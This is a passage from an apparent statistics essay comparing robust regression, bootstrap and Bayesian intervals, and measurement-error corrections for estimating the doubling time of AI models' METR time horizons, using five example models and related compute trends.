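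That protection depends on the dates. If Opus 4.6 had come out more than 437 days after the first model instead of 346, the same tilt would have reduced the total, and its horizon alone could have controlled the fitted line. *Robust Regression Using Repeated Medians* (Siegel, 1980) illustrates this with one isolated point at the edge of a data set. The formal breakdown point is so low because it covers the worst case, in which a bad observation can have any date as well as any value. Release dates are seldom badly wrong, so the concern for an AI series is whether one model came out long before or after the others.

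### Medians of slopes

The least-squares slope is also a weighted average of the slopes between all pairs of observations. Each pair's weight is proportional to the square of the time between its two observations (Hössjer, Rousseeuw and Croux, 1994, *Asymptotics of the Repeated Median Slope Estimator*). For the five models, the four pairs that include Claude Opus 4.6 have 58% of the total weight.

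Other ways of combining these slopes are older than least squares. Hössjer and colleagues report that in 1757 the scholar Roger Boscovich averaged the ten slopes between his five observations, then averaged them again without the highest and the lowest. On the five AI models, his two methods give doubling times of 97 and 102 days.

The Theil–Sen estimator, named after Henri Theil and Pranab Sen, takes the median of the slopes:

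b = median of (yⱼ − yᵢ)/(xⱼ − xᵢ) over all pairs i < j

For large samples its breakdown point is 29%. If a share ε of the observations is bad, a share (1 − ε)² of the pairs contains no bad observations, and the median is safe as long as that share is more than half. Setting (1 − ε)² to one half gives ε = 1 − 1/√2, or 0.293.

With n observations, of which m are bad, (n − m)(n − m − 1)/2 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs contain only good observations. Four observations form six pairs, and one bad observation spoils three of them. The median of six slopes is the average of the middle two, so three spoiled slopes can move it without limit. Five observations form ten pairs, and one bad observation spoils four of them, so the median stays within the range of the six good slopes.

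| Bad observations to survive | Observations needed | Good pairs | All pairs | Share of bad observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 20% |
| 2 | 8 | 15 | 28 | 25% |
| 3 | 11 | 28 | 55 | 27% |
| 4 | 15 | 55 | 105 | 27% |

Two bad observations out of seven are within the 29% limit, but the Theil–Sen estimate is not protected against them because only ten of the 21 pairs avoid both. With three observations there is no protection at all. The slope from the first to the last is always between the other two slopes, so the estimate ignores the middle observation.

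The Theil–Sen estimator loses little precision on clean data. *Smoothed Rank-Based Regression Estimation Using Wilcoxon Score Functions* (2026) reports that its efficiency with normal noise matches that of the rank-based Wilcoxon estimator, which is about 95%. Hössjer and colleagues give 91.5%. The figures differ because the efficiency depends on how the observation dates are distributed. The higher figure applies to evenly spaced dates and the lower one to normally distributed dates.

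Theil (1950), in *A rank-invariant method of linear and polynomial regression analysis*, also used the pairwise slopes to build a confidence interval that requires the noise to be independent but not normal. Reaching 95% confidence takes at least five observations. Five independent noise values can fall in 120 equally likely orders, and the true slope lies outside the range of all ten pairwise slopes in only two of them, when the noise rises at every step or falls at every step. The full range therefore has a confidence level of 98.3%. For the five AI models it runs from 50 to 188 days. Dropping the most extreme slope at each end narrows the interval to 63–158 days but lowers the confidence level to 91.7%, and no level in between is available.

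Siegel's repeated median is more resistant. It first takes the median slope of the lines through each observation, then the median of those medians:

b = medianᵢ ( medianⱼ≠ᵢ (yⱼ − yᵢ)/(xⱼ − xᵢ) )

One bad observation can affect only one slope in each good observation's list, so it can't distort the final median without distorting many of the separate medians first. Siegel proved that the estimate stays bounded when more than (n + 1)/2 observations are good. That allows one bad observation out of five, the same as Theil–Sen, but in larger samples it allows more than Theil–Sen does: three out of eight, four out of ten and nine out of twenty.

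With normal noise, the repeated median estimates a slope less precisely than least squares does. In Siegel's simulations with evenly spaced observations, its efficiency was 69% at ten observations and 73% at twenty. Because the precision of a slope rises quickly with the length of the series, a repeated median on ten evenly spaced models is still about as precise as least squares on nine.

Hössjer and colleagues report a much lower efficiency of 38% at ten observations. They drew the dates at random from a normal distribution and compared the variance with a theoretical minimum that least squares itself doesn't reach in a sample of ten. Relative to least squares, their result is about 55%, close to the 53% that Siegel found with random dates. They also found that the efficiency eventually falls to 40.5% as the sample grows, but it is still about 54% at 40,000 observations, so the large-sample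 figure is irrelevant to any AI trend.

### Fitting part of the data

Least trimmed squares ignores the largest residuals completely. It looks for the line that minimises

r²₍₁₎ + r²₍₂₎ + … + r²₍ₕ₎

where the squared residuals are sorted from smallest to largest and h is just over half the number of observations. A close relative, Rousseeuw's least median of squares, finds the narrowest strip that covers half of the points. In his simulation with 20 bad points out of 50, that method gave a slope of 0.97, where the repeated median gave 0.30. It held up even with 24 bad points.

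Least trimmed squares has the highest possible breakdown point, but *Robust Linear Regression* (2014), a review of these methods, classes it and its relatives as low in efficiency. With normal noise and half the data trimmed, its large-sample efficiency is about 7%.

With five observations, h is 3, so any three points that lie on a line give a perfect fit, wherever the other two are. Of the five AI models, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are the three that come closest to lying on a line. Fitting only these three gives a doubling time of 158 days, but it leaves out the first and last models, which provide most of the information about the slope.

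The next-best trio, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, fits almost as well and gives 97 days. If METR had measured GPT-5's horizon at 196 minutes instead of 214, this trio would have fitted best, and the estimate would have dropped from 158 to 97 days. The same 8% change moves the least-squares estimate by less than a day.

MM-estimation is designed to combine a high breakdown point with high efficiency. It starts with a highly resistant fit, uses that fit to estimate the scale of the noise, and refits with a weight function that falls to zero for very large residuals. The usual settings give a 50% breakdown point and 95% efficiency in large samples. Rousseeuw proposed a similar two-stage method to improve his own estimator.

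Five observations are too few for the first stage. The starting line may go through either of the two trios, and a trio that lies almost exactly on a line has such small residuals that the method underestimates the noise and may reject good models in the second stage. Rousseeuw multiplied his noise estimate by a correction factor for small samples, 1.8 in an example with 20 observations and six parameters, but no correction can determine which three of the five models the line should fit.

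### The ten slopes of the example

The five models form these ten pairs, from the slowest growth to the fastest:

| Pair | Days apart | Doublings | Doublings per 100 days | Doubling time in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Opus 4.5 | 109 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 188 |
| o3, Opus 4.5 | 222 | 1.40 | 0.63 | 158 |
| o3, GPT-5 | 113 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 137 |
| o3, Opus 4.6 | 295 | 2.57 | 0.87 | 115 |
| 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4.5 | 273 | 2.42 | 0.88 | 113 |
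| GPT-5, Opus 4.6 | 182 | 1.75 | 0.96 | 104 |
| 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4.6 | 346 | 3.58 | 1.04 | 97 |
| 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 | 164 | 1.83 | 1.12 | 89 |
| Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | 73 | 1.17 | 1.60 | 63 |
| 3.7 Sonnet, o3 | 51 | 1.01 | 1.98 | 50 |

The median is the average of the fifth and sixth slopes, 0.92 doublings per 100 days. The Theil–Sen doubling time is therefore 108 days, nearly identical to the least-squares result. The next table shows the fit repeated with Claude Opus 4.6 at each end of its interval, and adds the other estimators. The Student-t regression has four degrees of freedom.

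| Estimator | Opus 4.6 at 12 hours | At 5 hours | At 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 109 days | 154 days | 70 days |
| Huber | 109 days | 154 days | 66 days |
| Student-t errors | 106 days | 159 days | 70 days |
| Theil–Sen | 108 days | 153 days | 71 days |
| Repeated median | 118 days | 159 days | 82 days |
| Least absolute deviations | 104 days | 158 days | 89 days |
| Least trimmed squares | 158 days | 158 days | 158 days |

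The Theil–Sen estimate moves almost as much as the least-squares estimate, even though five observations are enough to limit how far one bad value can move it. If Opus 4.6's horizon were infinite, its four slopes would be the four highest, and the median would be the average of the two highest slopes among the remaining six, giving a doubling time of 64 days. If its horizon were close to zero, the estimate would be 172 days. One observation can therefore move the estimate anywhere between 64 and 172 days, and using the value at the top of Opus 4.6's actual interval moves it most of the way to the lower limit.

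In a large sample, the slopes near the median are so close together that moving a few places up or down the list barely changes the estimate. A sample of five gives only ten slopes, so moving one place can change it a lot. The last observation also belongs to 40% of the pairs in a sample of five, but only 10% in a sample of twenty.

The repeated median moves somewhat less, but with five models it depends on how the median of an even number of values is defined, which rarely matters elsewhere. Each model has four slopes, so its median falls between the middle two. Averaging those two gives 118 days. Hössjer and colleagues take the higher one, which gives 104 days, and always taking the lower one gives 137. This arbitrary choice shifts the result by more than most of the changes of method in the first column.

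Least trimmed squares looks perfectly stable in the table because it always excludes Opus 4.6 from the fit. That stability is accidental, because if Opus 4.6 were at 68 hours instead of 66, it would form the best-fitting trio with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, and the estimated doubling time would drop from 158 days to 57.

Least absolute deviations responds least to a high value, which one would not expect from its breakdown point. Its advantage comes from this particular set of dates and is no reason to prefer the method in general.

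The usual formula for the standard errors of M-estimators such as Huber's is also unreliable in small samples, according to *Robust Regression*, an online appendix to a textbook on regression in the programming language R.

### Mean, median and trimmed mean of gaps

For cycle lengths, the obvious robust alternative to the mean gap is the median. A trimmed mean, which drops equally many of the longest and shortest gaps and averages the rest, is between the two. The Hodges–Lehmann estimator, the median of the averages of all pairs of gaps, is the counterpart of Theil–Sen. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) works out its breakdown point by the same kind of counting, and the estimator also needs five values to withstand one bad one.

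The numbered GPT models had four completed gaps when GPT-5 came out, and GPT-6 Astra added a fifth, of 392 days.

| Estimate of the cycle length | Four gaps | Five gaps | Bad gaps survived out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 654 days | 601 days | 0 |
| Median | 673 days | 469 days | 2 |
| Mean without the longest and shortest | 673 days | 579 days | 1 |
| Hodges–Lehmann | 654 days | 634 days | 1 |

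The median has the highest breakdown point, but it moved the most when the fifth gap was added, by 204 days, even though that gap was not extreme. The median of the first four gaps was the midpoint between the middle two, 469 and 877 days, and a fifth gap outside that range moved it to one of those values. With five normally distributed gaps, the median is 70% efficient relative to the mean, and the trimmed mean is 88% efficient.

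A wrong date also distorts a median more than the table suggests. Dating GPT-2 to its full release in November 2019 leaves the mean at 601 days but raises the median from 469 to 512.

When gaps are skewed, the median also differs from the mean. For exponentially distributed gaps, it is 69% of the mean. The median gap is a reasonable guide to the next release, but five cycles take on average five times the mean, so a forecaster who multiplies the median by five will expect the fifth release too early. A trimmed mean has a smaller bias in the same direction.

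Robust lines can be more useful than robust averages when events follow a timetable. Bakun and Lindh left the 1934 earthquake out of their Parkfield forecast because it came about a decade early. A Theil–Sen line through all six dates limits the effect of 1934 without excluding it, and gives a cycle of about 21 years and a central forecast of 1986. That falls between the 1983 forecast from least squares on all six dates and the 1988 forecast from Bakun and Lindh's reduced set. The estimator works well here because the unusual event isn't at the end of the series and the other five are fairly regular. However, it still wrongly assumes a timetable, and its forecast is 18 years too early.

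### Robust methods in AI forecasting

Robust fits of AI trends seem to be rare. METR estimates its doubling time with ordinary least squares on the logarithms of the horizons, according to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. In other fields, the Theil–Sen estimator is a standard robust method for estimating trends, such as those in water quality and wind speed, where analysts often have long, noisy series.

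The closest example in work on time horizons concerns an earlier step, estimating each model's horizon. In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, Gulyas (2026) recalculated the horizons of 18 models from 2023 to 2025. METR fits each model's success rate with a symmetric S-shaped curve, while Gulyas used isotonic regression, which assumes only that success never rises as tasks get longer. Isotonic regression predicted held-out results slightly better, with an average squared error 8% lower.

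The doubling time of the 50% horizon rose from 121 days to 130, while that of the 80% horizon fell from 121 to 111. The change makes each model's horizon depend less on the assumed shape of the curve. It doesn't protect the trend against an unusual model, because the newest of the 18 horizons still have the most leverage.

Medians are sometimes used to summarize several trends, as in the dispute over Grok 3. A median works much better there than in a single short series, because there are enough capability levels to keep it stable when one of them is extreme.

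### When the newest value is the news

The main objection to robust fits is that they suppress early evidence of a change in the pace of AI progress, which is what a forecaster most wants to notice. Such a change appears first in the newest model, which then looks like an outlier. A method that discounts outliers will keep giving the old pace, perhaps for a year or more, and the larger the change, the more it will discount the new model. An outlying AI model usually reflects something real, unlike an error in a laboratory measurement.

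To see how long the delay can be, suppose five models follow a noiseless trend of one doubling per release, and each later release brings two doublings. The table gives each method's slope estimate for the whole series.

| Releases at the new pace | Least squares | Theil–Sen | Repeated median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.29 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

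The repeated median shows no acceleration after three releases at twice the old pace, then jumps to the same value as the other two estimators. Its high breakdown point causes the delay, since the three faster releases are three of eight observations, the most corruption it can resist. Theil–Sen lags by about one release and catches up by the fourth.

The objection is therefore strong against the repeated median and weaker against Theil–Sen. Least squares doesn't detect a change in pace well either. After four releases it still puts the pace at 1.5, when the current pace is 2, because any single line through the whole history averages the old pace with the new one. A forecaster who suspects a change needs a model that allows the pace to vary.

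Rousseeuw advised running a resistant fit and a least-squares fit together. He thought the least-squares result could be trusted if the two agreed closely. If they differ, the residuals from the resistant fit identify the observations responsible. This answers much of the objection, because it flags the newest model instead of ignoring it. In the table, an analyst who saw the gap between 1.14 and 1.00 after the first fast release would check that release, but couldn't tell from the gap whether the value was an error or an acceleration.

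With only five observations, the advice works less well whether the methods agree or disagree. Least squares and Theil–Sen give 109 and 108 days for the example models, but they also give 70 and 71 when Opus 4.6's value is set to 66 hours, so their agreement is no evidence that the value is right. Least trimmed squares differs from both by about 50 days, but this is a false alarm caused by fitting only three points. Rousseeuw regarded a high breakdown point as necessary for a good method but not sufficient.

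With fewer than eight observations, refitting without each model in turn is more informative than any robust line, because it shows which value the estimate depends on. With about eight or more, Theil–Sen can tolerate two bad values and is worth reporting alongside least squares, because it loses little precision and has no constant to tune. The repeated median becomes useful at ten or more observations when several values may be wrong, as long as the forecaster remembers that it reacts late to a real change.

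## Confidence intervals, bootstraps and measurement error

Least squares and Theil–Sen give doubling times of 109 and 108 days for the five example models, but both estimates could be wrong by far more than a day. An interval describes how much an estimate would change if someone repeated the study and part of it turned out differently. Depending on the method, that part may be each AI model's distance from the trend line, the choice of models, or the choice of tasks. Two 95% intervals can therefore cover entirely different errors, and comparing their widths makes little sense without knowing which errors each one covers.

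### Four kinds of interval

The regression t-interval treats the models and their dates as fixed and only the deviations from the line as random. For the five models, it extends 3.18 standard errors either side of the slope, which gives a doubling time of 79 to 174 days. The interval reflects measurement error only if the error adds scatter around the line. It misses an error that raises every horizon by the same factor, and one that grows steadily over time and so makes the trend look steeper.

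A bootstrap replaces the confidence interval formula with repeated resampling. Epoch AI used one to estimate the growth of training compute from 63 frontier models released since 2018. In each of 500 rounds, a computer drew 63 models from the list with replacement, so some appeared several times and others not at all, and fitted a trend to the draw. The median growth rate was 4.17-fold a year, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 3.74 and 4.62. The corresponding doubling time is 5.8 months, with a range of 5.4 to 6.3. This range covers the middle 80% of resamples, and a 95% interval would be about 50% wider.

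This kind of bootstrap doesn't assume normal noise or equal scatter throughout the period, but it treats the models as independent draws. It also resamples only the models the analyst has already chosen to include, so its interval leaves out uncertainty about that choice. Epoch AI checked the choice separately and found similar growth for the top 5, 10 and 15 models and for start years from 2017 to 2019.

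Missing data had a larger effect. Growth in training compute should equal the product of growth in hardware speed, number of chips and training time. Epoch AI's median estimates for these are 1.41-fold, 1.69-fold and 1.53-fold a year, which multiply to 3.65, below the 10th percentile of the direct estimate of compute growth. The two results differ because different models lack different figures. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27-fold a year.

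METR's bootstrap resamples tasks. Its suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and a model typically attempts each task eight times. For each model, METR draws families with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts at each task, and refits the success curve that gives the horizon. It draws families first because drawing tasks separately would treat similar tasks as independent evidence.

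METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 comes from the same resampling, so it leaves out the scatter of models around the trend. With a large enough task suite, the interval would shrink almost to zero even if the trend were fitted to only three models.

A Bayesian credible interval starts from a prior, the probability distribution an analyst assigns to the slope before seeing the data. The analyst multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the data under each possible slope, then rescales the product to get the posterior distribution. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. With the usual flat priors for the line's level, its slope and the logarithm of the noise's standard deviation, it is identical to the t-interval.

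With only five observations, a more informative prior can change the result considerably. Suppose an analyst treats the noise level as known and centres the prior on the slope implied by the seven-month doubling time that METR published in March 2025. If the prior's standard deviation is half that slope, the estimated doubling time is 119 days, with an interval of 97 to 155. If it is a tenth of that slope, the estimate is 185 days, with an interval of 160 to 219, which excludes the least-squares estimate. Both results are correct given their priors, so a forecaster should show how much the prior contributes. METR's later figure of 131 days would be a worse centre for the prior, because METR calculated it partly from the same models.

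A Bayesian calculation doesn't guarantee that an interval will contain the true value at the stated rate either. *Credible intervals and bootstrap confidence intervals in monotone regression* (2023) examines credible intervals for a curve that never changes direction, and shows that one published method amounts to a percentile bootstrap, which takes the middle 95% of resampled results. The intervals contained the true value too often in very large samples, of around 20,000 observations, and too rarely in smaller ones.

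| Interval | What varies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Regression t-interval | Each model's deviation from the line | Correlated deviations, errors common to all models, the choice of models |
| Bootstrap over models | Which models are in the sample | Correlated deviations, errors common to all models, the rule for choosing models |
| METR's bootstrap | Task families, tasks and attempts | Scatter of models around the trend, errors in task lengths, the shape of the success curve |
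| Bayesian credible interval | The slope and other unknowns, starting from the prior | Errors in the prior and in the assumed form of the trend and noise |

### Resampling five models

Epoch AI's bootstrap works reasonably well with 63 models but breaks down with five. Of the 5⁵, or 3,125, equally likely ways to draw five models from five with replacement, more than half contain three or fewer distinct models.

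| Distinct models in the resample | Share of resamples |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 9.6% |
| 3 | 48.0% |
| 4 | 38.4% |
| 5 | 3.8% |

A resample with only one distinct model has no slope, and a resample with two gives the slope of the line between them. About a third of the resamples leave out Claude Opus 4.6, and 8% leave out both the first and last models, which provide most of the information about the slope.

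With so few possible resamples, one can calculate the bootstrap distribution exactly. The middle 95% of slopes correspond to doubling times from 88 to 161 days. On the slope scale, this interval is 25% narrower than the t-interval, although the bootstrap assumes less. Its ends also come from odd resamples that leave out Claude Opus 4.6, the latest and strongest of the five models. The 88 days come from resamples with Claude 3.7 Sonnet three times and o3 and GPT-5 once each, and the 161 days from resamples with Claude Opus 4.5 three times and o3 and GPT-5 once each.

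Percentile intervals are too narrow in small samples. *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2024) measured how often these intervals contain the true mean of a normal distribution. The table shows the results for nominal 95% intervals from 5,000 resamples.

| Observations | Actual coverage | Average length compared with the t-interval |
|---|---|---|
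| 5 | 83.8% | 62% |
| 31 | 93.6% | 94% |
| 301 | 94.6% | 99% |

With five observations, a bootstrap interval for the mean can have at most 93.75% coverage, however many resamples it uses. Each observation has an even chance of being above the true mean, so all five are on the same side of it in one sample out of 16. In those samples, no average of resampled values can reach the true mean.

*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) attributes most of the shortfall to two causes. Resampling understates the spread because it measures deviations from the sample's own average, which is always closer to the data than the true mean is. The percentile interval is also only about as wide as one based on a normal distribution, so it lacks the extra width that Student's t adds when the noise level is poorly known. With five observations, these effects together make the interval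 37% too narrow. Hesterberg remarks that people tend to get this backwards, using the bootstrap for small samples and classical formulas for large ones.

For regression, Hesterberg suggests resampling residuals instead of whole observations. The analyst fits a line, adds a randomly drawn residual to each fitted value and refits. Every date is kept, so no resample omits the first or last model. The intervals are still too narrow, more so than for an average, because fitting a line uses two degrees of freedom instead of one. With independent normal noise, a nominal 95% percentile interval for the slope would contain the true value about 77% of the time with five observations, 88% with ten and 92% with twenty.

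Several corrections exist, but most need more data than five models provide. Hesterberg's expanded percentile interval uses more extreme percentiles, which for the mean of five observations are the 0.1th and 99.9th instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th. Coverage improves greatly but remains poor at that sample size. For a slope through five points, the same correction would need a percentile that only one resample in 50,000 goes beyond, but five points have only 3,125 possible resamples.

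The bootstrap-t performed best overall in Hesterberg's simulations. It divides each resampled slope's difference from the original slope by that resample's own standard error, then uses the spread of these ratios in place of Student's t table. For averages from a strongly skewed population, the bootstrap-t needed about 100 observations to bring the error rate on each side within a tenth of its nominal value, while the percentile interval needed about 2,400 and the ordinary t-interval about 5,000. With the five AI models, however, any resample that contains only two distinct models fits its line perfectly, so its standard error is zero and its ratio is infinite. The ratio is positive infinity in 4.8% of resamples and negative infinity in another 4.8%. A 95% interval leaves out only 2.5% on each side, so it has no finite end in either direction.

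A double bootstrap resamples each resample to estimate how often the interval misses, then adjusts the interval's nominal level. *Calibrated Percentile Double Bootstrap For Robust Linear Regression Inference* (2015) compared intervals for regression coefficients with a target coverage of 90%. Actual coverage was mostly between 85% and 92%, and only the calibrated double bootstrap was consistently above 90%. But with five models, the second round would mostly resample sets of three or fewer distinct models.

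For five to ten observations, the ordinary t-interval is a better choice than a bootstrap that resamples whole models, if it is reasonable to assume independent noise. The bootstrap becomes useful at perhaps 20 or 30 observations, when each resample roughly resembles the original series.

### A very narrow interval

The t-interval can also be much too narrow in a longer series if the deviations are correlated. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) fits a line to the training compute of 47 frontier models from 2010 to 2024 and reports a doubling time of 5.3 months, with a 95% interval of 5.1 to 5.5.

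The arithmetic is correct for independent deviations. But a company's successive models share hardware, budgets and engineers, and rivals respond to one another, so a large training run makes another large one more likely. The next table uses the published fit with evenly spaced models and varies only the correlation between each model's deviation and the next model's.

| Assumption about the deviations | 95% interval for the doubling time |
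|---|---|
| Independent | 5.1 to 5.5 months |
| Correlation of 0.5 between neighbours | 4.9 to 5.7 months |
| Correlation of 0.8 between neighbours | 4.7 to 6.1 months |
| Random walk, all scatter from lasting shocks | about 4 to 8 months |

The last row is an extreme case, since some of the scatter must come from rough compute estimates and differences between developers, but even a moderate correlation doubles the width of the interval. Epoch AI's constant-rate fit for frontier models, 5.3-fold a year, corresponds to a doubling time of 5.0 months, which is outside the published interval. Its preferred recent rate of 4.2-fold, which allows for a slowdown around 2018, corresponds to 5.8 months. The interval therefore doesn't fully capture how much the result depends on choices about the data and the shape of the trend.

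A close fit is weak evidence of precision when there are only five points, as in another series that O'Neill and colleagues fitted. It tracks the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The required size halved every 3.3 months, with an interval of 2.5 to 5.1 months. The line accounts for 96% of the variation, almost the same as the 98% for compute, but relative to the estimate, the interval is about ten times as wide as the one for compute.

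The published short series are also a selection of those that happened to lie close to a straight line. O'Neill and colleagues kept only fits that accounted for at least half of the variation and whose interval was narrower than twice the doubling time. This left 158 of 298 series, from which they chose 12 to publish. With five points, a fit meets the width rule only if it accounts for at least about 90% of the variation, while a 47-point series can pass with 50%.

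### From task results to a time horizon

Each time horizon is itself an estimate from a fitted curve. METR models the chance that an AI model succeeds at a task as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the time a skilled human needs, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely, with less weight per task for large families. The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers, as h × (1/4)^(1/β). At β = 0.6, which roughly fits Claude Opus 4.6, it is a tenth of the 50% horizon.

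Two numbers determine the whole curve, so tasks far from the horizon also affect the horizon estimate. The blogger shash42 criticised the results for this reason in *How to game the METR plot* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours, yet its original 50% horizon was 59 minutes. Its failures on all six tasks of two to four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests, had pulled the curve down. The original suite had just 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range where frontier horizons stayed for most of 2025.

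The critique is right about individual models. Adding a few cybersecurity exercises to a model's training could noticeably change its horizon, and none of METR's intervals account for that. The critique is less convincing about the long-run trend. A METR employee replied that several other curves still give exponential growth, because the tasks are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of the time humans take and models' raw scores rise steadily. Another reader estimated each horizon using only tasks of similar length. The intervals became somewhat wider because each estimate used fewer tasks, but the trend was similar.

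Converting scores to horizons also magnifies small differences. Another commenter noted that Claude Opus 4.5 had a raw score of about 75% and GPT-5 about 70%, but Opus 4.5's horizon was about twice as long on the suite METR was using then. Solving a few more or fewer tasks can therefore change the estimated horizon a lot, particularly for the strongest models.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by estimate | Estimate divided by lower end |
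|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 | 2.3 |

The intervals widen mainly upwards because METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours. At β = 0.6, a model with a one-hour horizon should succeed at 11% of 30-hour tasks, so the suite includes plenty of tasks that it nearly always fails. A model with a 12-hour horizon should still succeed at 37% of them. The data then cover the start of the decline in its success rate but not the end, so curves with very different horizons fit almost equally well.

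Repeated attempts at the same task add less information than independent attempts would. Drew Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of model-task pairs, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, whereas METR's formula would predict about 60% if attempts were independent. If any two attempts had a correlation of 0.5, eight attempts would contain as much information as 1.8 independent ones.

Resampling attempts also adds no variation when all eight attempts at a task have the same result. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that percentile bootstrap intervals cover the true success rate poorly in such cases, and recommends adding one artificial success and one artificial failure before resampling. This affects METR's intervals less because most of their width comes from resampling tasks and task families, but a benchmark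 that resampled only attempts could look far more precise than it is.

### Errors that models share

All the models are tested on nearly the same tasks, so their horizon estimates share many of the same errors. If the suite's two-hour tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, every model with a horizon near two hours will look stronger than it is. METR says that comparisons between models are therefore somewhat more precise than the separate confidence intervals suggest.

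Much of the error in horizon estimates can cancel when two measurements use the same tasks. METR measured o3's horizon on one set of tasks with its own testing software, Vivaria, and with Inspect, which replaced it. The estimates were 94 minutes with Vivaria (interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes with Inspect (39 to 150), so the intervals mostly overlap. METR also compared the success rates task by task, which removes the effect of each task's difficulty, and found that o3 did significantly better with Vivaria.

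The scatter of the five example models also suggests shared errors. If METR's intervals described independent errors, measurement error alone should scatter the models around the trend line by about 0.56 doublings, but the actual scatter is 0.31. With only five models, scatter that small would occur by chance roughly one time in five, but shared errors are a plausible explanation. Whether the errors are shared matters for the trend, because treating them as independent would give an interval of 73 to 215 days for the doubling time, even if the models' true horizons lay exactly on a line.

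Shared errors cancel out of the slope only when they are proportionally equal for short and long tasks. If every human time were twice the true one, all the horizons would be twice as long and the doubling time would still be 109 days. If the error affected only the longest tasks and doubled the horizons of the two Opus models, the true doubling time would be 172 days. METR argues that such errors hardly matter for the long-run trend, because it covers a very wide range of task lengths. It concedes that they could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025, because the times for most of the long tasks are estimated rather than measured.

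A March 2026 METR note by Alexander Barry tries to measure the error in task lengths. His analysis suggests that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. These errors don't just average out, because a task is more likely to be among the longest in the suite if someone has overestimated its length. The longest tasks are therefore probably shorter than their labels, which would make the estimated horizons of the strongest models too high.

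Barry estimated the effect with SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which adds more noise of the same kind to the task lengths, refits the curves on 200 noisy data sets at each noise level, and records how much the horizons rise. It then extends that relationship back to zero noise. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but hardly changed the horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. In the five-model example, correcting Opus 4.6 alone lengthens the doubling time from 109 to 128 days. The size of the correction is very uncertain. Barry couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%, and a 60% reduction would give a doubling time of 157 days. A simpler check, which capped all task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by 10–15%.

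Resampling tasks also doesn't account for uncertainty about the shape of the success curve. Barry tried eleven alternatives to METR's standard curve, and the estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. The version that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit was also one of the simplest, with the same β for every model. Estimating β separately for each model apparently adds more noise than information. After the SIMEX correction, the four curves Barry could compare gave similar estimates, from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes.

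Most of these results fall within METR's published intervals, but the changes mostly lower the 50% horizons of recent models and leave those of older models unchanged. A forecaster should therefore give the lower half of Claude Opus 4.6's interval more weight than the upper half, and consider doubling times longer than 109 days more likely than shorter ones.

### Whether equal multiples mean equal progress

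Even if task lengths were measured perfectly, doubling the horizon might not represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale. METR assumes in its formula that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, but Nguyen and Fithian found in October 2026 that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes.

In this analysis, every task had a difficulty and every AI model had an ability, and the chance of success depended on the difference between them. A flexible curve, the same for all 26 AI models in the data, related the time a task takes humans to its difficulty, though individual tasks and task families could deviate from it. The fitted curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so human time in that range is a poor predictor of whether an AI model will succeed.

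To check whether the extra flexibility helped, Nguyen and Fithian predicted results for task families left out of the fit. Their approach was more accurate than METR's formula with one β for all models on all 12 measures they used. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new horizon estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95% intervals. Resampling tasks could not have revealed this error, because every resample uses the same formula.

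The flat stretch does not affect the five example models, whose horizons are all an hour or more, but trends that start with GPT-4 cross it. However, Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart, and when they rescaled their ability estimates to minutes, the results matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's values therefore seem to track ability well, even where they are poor estimates of the length of task a model can handle. As measures of ability, the published doublings from the GPT-4 period may be more comparable with later ones than the flat stretch suggests.

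Nobody knows how difficulty rises with task length beyond 30 hours, where METR's tasks end. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should continue the present pattern. If difficulty levels off again, horizons could rise sharply with little improvement in ability. If difficulty rises more steeply, horizons could stall while ability keeps improving.

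## Telling a change of pace from noise

Every interval so far assumes that one trend ran through the whole series. Many arguments about AI progress in 2026 are about whether the trend changed, first in 2024 and again in late 2025. Statisticians use the term "structural break" for a date when a trend's slope or level changes.

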